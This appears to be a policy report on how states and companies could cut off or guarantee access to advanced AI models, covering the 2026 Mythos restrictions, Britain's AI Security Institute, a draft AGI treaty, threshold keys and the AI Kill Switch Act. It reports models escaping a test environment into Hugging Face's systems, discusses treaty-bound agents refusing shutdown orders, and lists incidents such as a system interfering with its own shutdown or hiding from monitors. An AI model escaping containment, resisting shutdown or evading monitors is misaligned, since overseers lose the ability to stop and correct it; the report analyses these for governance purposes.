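Lutnick's letter of 26 June, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The words now had a different sense. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption covered their foreign employees, such as a French engineer at an American power company, but a French power company still could not use the model.

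Being on such a list would probably have helped an ally in June, when officials were deciding whom to readmit first. The list would also give Washington a precise register of foreign users, making it easier to cut off one country without affecting the others.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

In September Britain had trouble keeping a different kind of access, the kind its AI Security Institute needs to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The institute, set up in 2023, often tests models before their release. It relies on arrangements with the developers, and no law obliges an American company to hand over a model.

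Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute, although it had shared earlier models. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received it. It is uncertain whether the American government was behind the exclusion. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes it to a request from Washington. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggests that it may have been an isolated decision, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier.

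The American role became clearer three weeks later, on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier test of GPT-6 Astra.

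No report mentions a licence requirement or a threat of penalties this time. An informal request is even harder for the user to challenge than an is-informed letter, because there is no legal act for a court to annul. A company that saw what happened in June might also hesitate to refuse.

Britain regained its access through lobbying. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change the next day and credited talks between ministers and technology executives at a recent summit with King Charles III. Britain could also offer the institute's testing. The institute is the best-funded government body that regularly evaluates advanced models, and its tests can reveal flaws that the developers and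 American agencies have missed.

Access returned about three weeks after the September releases, too late for tests meant to find problems before those models reached the public. The new understanding may not last. Asked about its durability, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

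Britain now wants to develop more AI itself and use its G20 presidency to negotiate common principles for advanced AI. LBC expects this to cause friction with Trump, who has said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence".

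## Whether any guarantee could bind an AGI provider

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people can do, which today's models cannot. A country that relied on an AGI system for much of its office work, research and public administration would lose far more each day without it than most users lost in the June 2026 withdrawal. Three kinds of party could promise such a country continued service: the company that runs the system, the company's home state, or an organisation through which several states build the system together.

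### A promise from the company

Contracts, court orders, blocking statutes and escrow can all constrain a company, but they are usually effective only if the dependent user's country has a working copy of the system and people who can run it.

An AGI company would probably resist sending copies abroad more than software companies have. Anyone who steals the model's weights has most of the product, and the company's home government may forbid exporting them to keep them from foreign militaries. Local penalties on the scale of Germany's 500,000 euro maximum would be too small to deter a company selling AGI worldwide.

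AGI could also give the company a commercial motive to cut off customers. A cloud provider that drops an accountancy firm loses the firm's fees and gains nothing. A company with AGI could do the accounting work itself, so it might earn more by competing with the firm than by serving it. A non-discrimination clause would then have to guarantee outside customers the same terms as the company's own businesses. Competition law can sometimes impose such a duty, but slowly. Sun Microsystems complained to the European Commission in December 1998 that Microsoft was withholding technical information its rivals needed, and a European court upheld an order to share such information in September 2007.

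None of these devices offers much protection against an order from the company's own government, so a guarantee against such an order has to come from that government.

### A promise from the home state

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate standing assurances like those governments use to secure energy and defence supplies. Under these assurances, the home state would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its allies beforehand, exempt some allied users and offer remedies. They also want countries that buy American packages of chips, cloud services and models to insist on enforceable continuity guarantees and a right to buy a fallback.

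The exemption looks the most useful of these. It could have let foreign cyber defenders keep using Mythos 5 in June. A duty to consult would have achieved little then, because officials decided within about a day. Remedies are the hardest to obtain, because a customer generally cannot sue the US government for damages without its consent.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) expects the closest allies to negotiate for better models, shorter delays and clearer guarantees than other countries get. It argues that Washington should reserve revocation for emergencies and not use it as routine pressure. In return, these allies would accept common cybersecurity standards, incident reporting, controls on end users and limits on passing the technology on. If Washington wanted to suspend access, it could cite a breach of any of these duties.

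The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for American AI infrastructure, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A country that gives up its second supplier may face a longer outage if a cutoff comes. It may also gain little certainty, since the US Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access after lifting the June controls, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios report.

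A limit in American law would be firmer than an assurance in a joint statement, which the next administration can drop. In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using their emergency economic powers against trade in information materials such as books and films, and in 2020 two federal judges relied on that limit when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A similar exemption for AI services to allied users would give the provider grounds to challenge a cutoff in an American court. The exemption would have to cover export controls too, since the June directive rested on those, and Congress could still repeal it.

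### Counter-leverage from chips

A few places could retaliate against a cutoff because advanced AI chips depend on them. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them. The philosopher William MacAskill's proposal *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) lists threats that such countries could make to bring the United States into a joint project. They could withhold chips and lithography machines, sell them to China instead, or close their markets to American AI. By contrast, Hadshar recounts that European governments in the 1960s considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, realised that their technology was not good enough, and took the best deal they could get.

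Chip leverage takes effect far more slowly than an AI cutoff. American data centres already have their chips and can run them for years, so a Dutch ban on selling new chipmaking machines would mainly reduce later production, and it would hurt TSMC before it hurt Washington. The leverage may also weaken over time because, according to Chicago Policy Review, the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more pressure Washington feels to replace it with a domestic one. Most dependent countries have no such supplier, and those that do might use their leverage only for themselves. MacAskill's proposal even suggests that chip-supplying countries promise not to sell to states that the project regards as breaking its rules.

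### AI that refuses to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal paper, addresses the risk that a home state could go back on its promises once its lead in AI had made it far richer and stronger than other countries. As the lead grew, the threat of retaliation would do less to deter a cutoff. The paper proposes building the promise into the AI agents that the state uses. Developers would design these agents to follow their government's instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty. If officials told such an agent to block a protected country's accounts, it would check the order against the treaty and refuse. The paper suggests that this could create "nearly irrevocable commitments" to share the benefits of AI.

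According to the paper, this depends on solving several technical and legal problems. The most obvious limit for cutoffs is that a person can still switch off a server when the agent refuses to. The government could also retrain its agents, or replace them with others that had never been bound, so the treaty partners would need a way to verify which model was running. If the treaty had a security exception, the agent would have to decide whether an emergency was real, possibly from information its own government had selected. The paper discusses special rules of interpretation and tribunals for such cases. It mainly considers agents that states deploy and sets aside those of private companies, although companies run most of the services dependents would want to protect.

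### MacAskill's draft treaty

A joint project would replace the single home state with several governments that check one another. MacAskill's proposal includes a plain-English draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the early satellite organisation. He calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but it is detailed enough to show who could cut off whose access.

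The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop the system. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would have none. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds.

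A non-member would be "in good standing" if it had neither trained a very large model (above 10^27 calculations) without permission nor carried out cyberattacks or "other aggressive action" against members. It could then buy access to the project's models over the internet, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. A country not in good standing would lose all of this. MacAskill intends this to encourage outsiders to accept basic safety rules, so the power to cut them off is a deliberate part of the design.

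There are at least five ways in which a non-member could lose service:

| Action | Rule in the proposal | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the country not in good standing | Major decision | Two-thirds of the votes, and in one version six founders as well |
| Withdraw a model already on sale | Missing from the treaty's list of major decisions | Probably the United States alone |
| Raise prices or tighten usage limits | Ordinary decision | The United States alone |
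| Use a shutdown switch at the data centres | No vote mentioned | Perhaps any single founder |
| Refuse to decrypt the model's weights | Two-thirds of founders must agree to decrypt | Any four founders |

The two-thirds rule is weaker than it looks. The last 23% of shares would go on sale in stages, and unsold shares presumably carry no votes. At the start, at most 77 percentage points could vote, and the American 52 would be 67.5% of them, enough to pass a major decision alone. The United States would lose that two-thirds majority only when governments had bought more than one further point. Companies could buy most of the remaining shares without changing it. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 points, nearly everything the other eight founders hold.

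The main text of the proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits this safeguard. Without it, Washington might be able to remove a non-member's good standing by itself in the early years, instead of needing the agreement of five other founders.

The draft also does not specify what happens if a vote fails. If a country keeps its good standing until two-thirds vote to remove it, members with just over a third of the votes can protect it. If it must instead win a two-thirds vote to be recognised, the United States can keep it out, because the other members hold at most 48% of the votes. The draft names no court or arbitrator to hear the country's side, even though an accusation of a cyberattack may rest on secret evidence.

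Non-members would also give up most of their substitutes. Only members could buy the most advanced chips, and non-members would need permission to train a large model. The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan, by contrast, leaves its users free to enrich uranium. A country that signed up as a non-member would accept a long recovery time after a cutoff in exchange for a promise that others could vote to revoke.

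A non-member negotiating over this draft should probably first ask that withdrawing a deployed model count as a major decision, requiring the agreement of six founders. It could also buy shares and join. Members get votes and access to chips, and the project could refuse a willing investor only by a major decision.

Voting rules would not restrain a founder that acted outside them. Half the project's computers would be on American soil, and the draft does not give the organisation the immunity from national law that INTELSAT had, so Washington could send the hired company a letter like the one Anthropic received. The other founders could complain, but ITSO's experience with Intelsat suggests that a supervising body without secure funding would achieve little. They could seek better terms when the temporary treaty is replaced by a permanent one, which is due within five years of AGI or by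 2045. Hadshar records that INTELSAT's permanent agreements capped the American share of the votes at 40%, down from 60.1%. But once the United States had AGI, it might see less need for allies and be less willing to make such a concession.

### Threshold keys

The proposal tries to stop the United States from taking the system. The project would encrypt the model's weights, if that proves technically feasible, and distribute parts to the founders so that decrypting the weights would require two-thirds of them to agree. Cryptographers call this a threshold scheme, in which each of n holders has a share of the key and any k of them together can recover it.

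In 1979, Adi Shamir published the best-known method for splitting a key among several holders. If the key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it, the dealer who splits the key picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each holder a different point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two holders can draw the line through their points and read off 7. One holder learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. For a threshold of six, the dealer uses a curve that takes at least six points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and clock arithmetic, but the principle is the same.

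The scheme stops any group smaller than k from taking the model. It also means that

n − k + 1

holders can deny service by refusing to cooperate, because too few are then left to reach the threshold. With nine founders and a threshold of six, four can block decryption. Lowering the threshold to three would mean that seven had to refuse, but any three founders could then take the model for themselves. A threshold of five needs five founders either way. No choice of k makes both theft and denial difficult, since raising the number needed for one lowers the number needed for the other.

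The effect also depends on how often the data centres need the key. If they decrypt the weights once and keep them in memory, four dissatisfied founders can't stop the service until the next restart, and the state hosting the data centres might be able to copy the decrypted weights in the meantime. If the data centres have to request the key every day, the founders have a much better check on that state, but any four of them can also end the service within a day.

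Shared shutdown switches raise a similar problem. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to the switches, although the proposal doesn't say whether one of them could act alone. Suppose that each could, and that each had an independent 2% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one switch gets used would be

1 − 0.98^9 ≈ 17%

The 2% is an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure. For the firm in the earlier example, which loses 2 million euros a day for 180 days, the expected loss would rise from about 7 million euros a year with one switch-holder to about 60 million with nine. If two founders had to act together, the annual chance of a cutoff would fall from about 17% to about 1.3%. The founders are allies, though, and a crisis that led one to press its switch would make others more likely to do the same. That would lower the 17% and raise the 1.3%.

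Switches and keys let a founder prevent misuse by denying everyone the system, but they cannot make another state's data centre keep serving anyone. To guarantee its own service, a founder needs a copy it can decrypt and run without the others, which the threshold scheme prevents.

### A project without the United States

Countries outside the United States and China could instead build their own system and share it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that these countries will otherwise be dependent if they adopt American or Chinese systems and weak if they don't. The partnership it proposes would pool computers, researchers and data, and guarantee its members access to the resulting models.

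They also suggest that several members with different interests would find it harder than a single state to keep up a blanket refusal to share. That may be true when the refusal is aimed at countries outside the partnership, but a member that the others turned against would have less reason to feel safe, as Russia found at CERN. The blueprint leaves voting rules and licences to the founders, so they could still ban expulsion and give each member the right to hold its own copy.

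The partnership would be small at first. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had AI computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States, according to the blueprint. It projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and the computers for it about $20.6 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski found no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to building the most advanced models alone, though pooled spending would improve the odds.

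Many of the chips would still come from American companies, and the blueprint assumes they stay available. The United States could therefore slow the partnership down, but it would find it much harder to stop a model already running on members' own machines. That makes a pooled project a stronger guarantee than access to somebody else's system, provided its models are good enough for the work.

### Shutting down a dangerous model

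This report has so far treated cutoffs as something to prevent, but the ability to shut off a service may matter most for AGI. A promise not to interrupt service, like the Energy Charter Treaty's rule for gas in transit, could keep a dangerous model running during a legal dispute.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of the model-hosting site Hugging Face. They roamed the internet unchecked for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski object to calling the models rogue. They say the models followed their instructions, and that people had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. On either account, somebody needed to be able to stop the models quickly.

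Penalties for interrupting service would discourage a provider from shutting down a model that may be dangerous. Suppose a company sees signs that its model is attacking other companies' computers, and the penalty for a wrongful shutdown is 300 million euros. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that an arbitrator will call the shutdown unjustified, the expected cost of shutting down is 90 million euros. Leaving the model on might cause billions in damage, but mostly to other people, so the company has a reason to wait for better evidence.

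Local copies make this difficulty worse, because nobody abroad can switch them off, even if they turn out to be dangerous. Each host state could control the switch for its own copy and promise by treaty to use it when necessary. But if nine states each had a 98% chance of complying, the chance that at least one copy stayed on would again be about 17%.

A treaty-following agent that refused an order to end a service guaranteed by treaty would also be refusing an order to shut down, which is among the behaviours safety researchers most want to rule out. The treaty would therefore have to leave decisions about safety shutdowns to humans.

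MacAskill values the ability to pause AI development, even for a few months, as systems become more capable. Pausing the training of new models does not cut anyone off from existing ones, so a treaty could allow training pauses freely and put conditions on cutoffs.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a US House bill on emergency shutdowns on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It was still in committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

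The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Operators would have to be able to stop the system, cut off users' access and suspend particular accounts. After a "covered incident", the secretary of homeland security could order a company to use these powers. Covered incidents include a system interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. Companies that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

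The bill has some of the protections that dependents lacked in June. It lists the grounds for an order, and it requires the response to be proportionate to the danger and the company to notify users where practicable. Officials writing the rules would also have to consider requiring companies to move users who depend on a system to a backup or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) explains that officials could therefore start with milder steps than a complete shutdown, such as limiting access or disabling one capability.

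But the bill gives users no right to challenge an order. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order stays in force during that time. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for restoring service.

An official could also read the listed grounds broadly. They include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and that could cover many ordinary malfunctions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thinks the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have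 left it unclear who may trigger such switches and when. The grounds may also miss the Hugging Face breach that prompted the bill, because they exclude structured testing and the breach began in a test.

The bill does not take away the Commerce Department's power to send letters like the one of 12 June. It could even make selective cutoffs easier, because it would require companies to be able to suspend any account the secretary identifies as a risk.

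### A narrower continuity clause

A treaty could protect continuity of service without forbidding shutdowns. The home state or the provider could stop a model immediately, but only by citing a ground listed in the treaty. The provider would then move users to an earlier model, and an assessor independent of the home state would have a fixed period, perhaps ten days, to decide whether the ground was real. Penalties would apply only if the home state kept the model shut down after the assessor had rejected its reasons, or stopped the provider from offering the earlier model.

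| | AI Kill Switch Act | Narrower clause |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Listed incidents, some of them broad | Listed in the treaty and stated for each shutdown |
| Who checks | Homeland Security, then an American court | An assessor independent of the home state |
| Earlier model | Officials must consider requiring one | Provider must offer one |
| Deadline | None for restoring service | Ten days for the assessor's decision |
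| Who can complain | The company | The company and the dependents |

The clause should also require any safety shutdown to cover American users as well as foreign ones. A model that is dangerous in itself is also dangerous when Americans use it, and if only certain users are dangerous, the provider can suspend them. The June letter's ban on all foreigners would have broken this rule unless the government extended it to Americans.

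The clause would have made a moderate difference to the rest of the June case. The government could still have stopped both models on 12 June. General users would have moved to Anthropic's older models, as they did anyway, but no older model could have replaced Mythos 5 for the organisations using it to find flaws. The assessor could have repeated Anthropic's test of whether other models produced the same result. A decision in Anthropic's favour on 22 June would have brought Fable 5 back about nine days sooner.

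The assessor might also have sided with the government. In ten days it could have established that the known bypass was minor, but not that nobody would find a worse one, so the result would have depended on which side had the burden of proof. Reasonable suspicion seems enough to justify a shutdown of a few days. To keep a service off for longer, the government should have to show why the danger remains.

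A clear case of danger is easier to handle, because the assessor would confirm it and the model would stay off. Customers would then need the earlier model to be good enough. If METR's trend continued, a model six months older would manage tasks only about a third as long, and customers might have built their work around the newer one. If the earlier model shared the flaw, the provider would have to shut it off too. People who depend on the service would still need a model from another provider, or employees who remember how to do the work.

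Finding a neutral assessor may be the hardest part. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party". But a qualified third party can still depend on one government for access to the models, as Britain's AI Security Institute did in September. An assessor would therefore need a working copy of each model before any dispute began, kept in a laboratory that the home state could not close.

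The home state might also ignore the assessor. The treaty could then make it pay from money it had deposited with a third party when it signed, so that no court had to collect. A missed deadline should release the money but leave the model switched off, because the assessor might be late for a good reason. The deposit would have to be very large to influence a government that thought its security was at stake, and the money would not keep a dependent country's hospitals or tax offices running while it waited.
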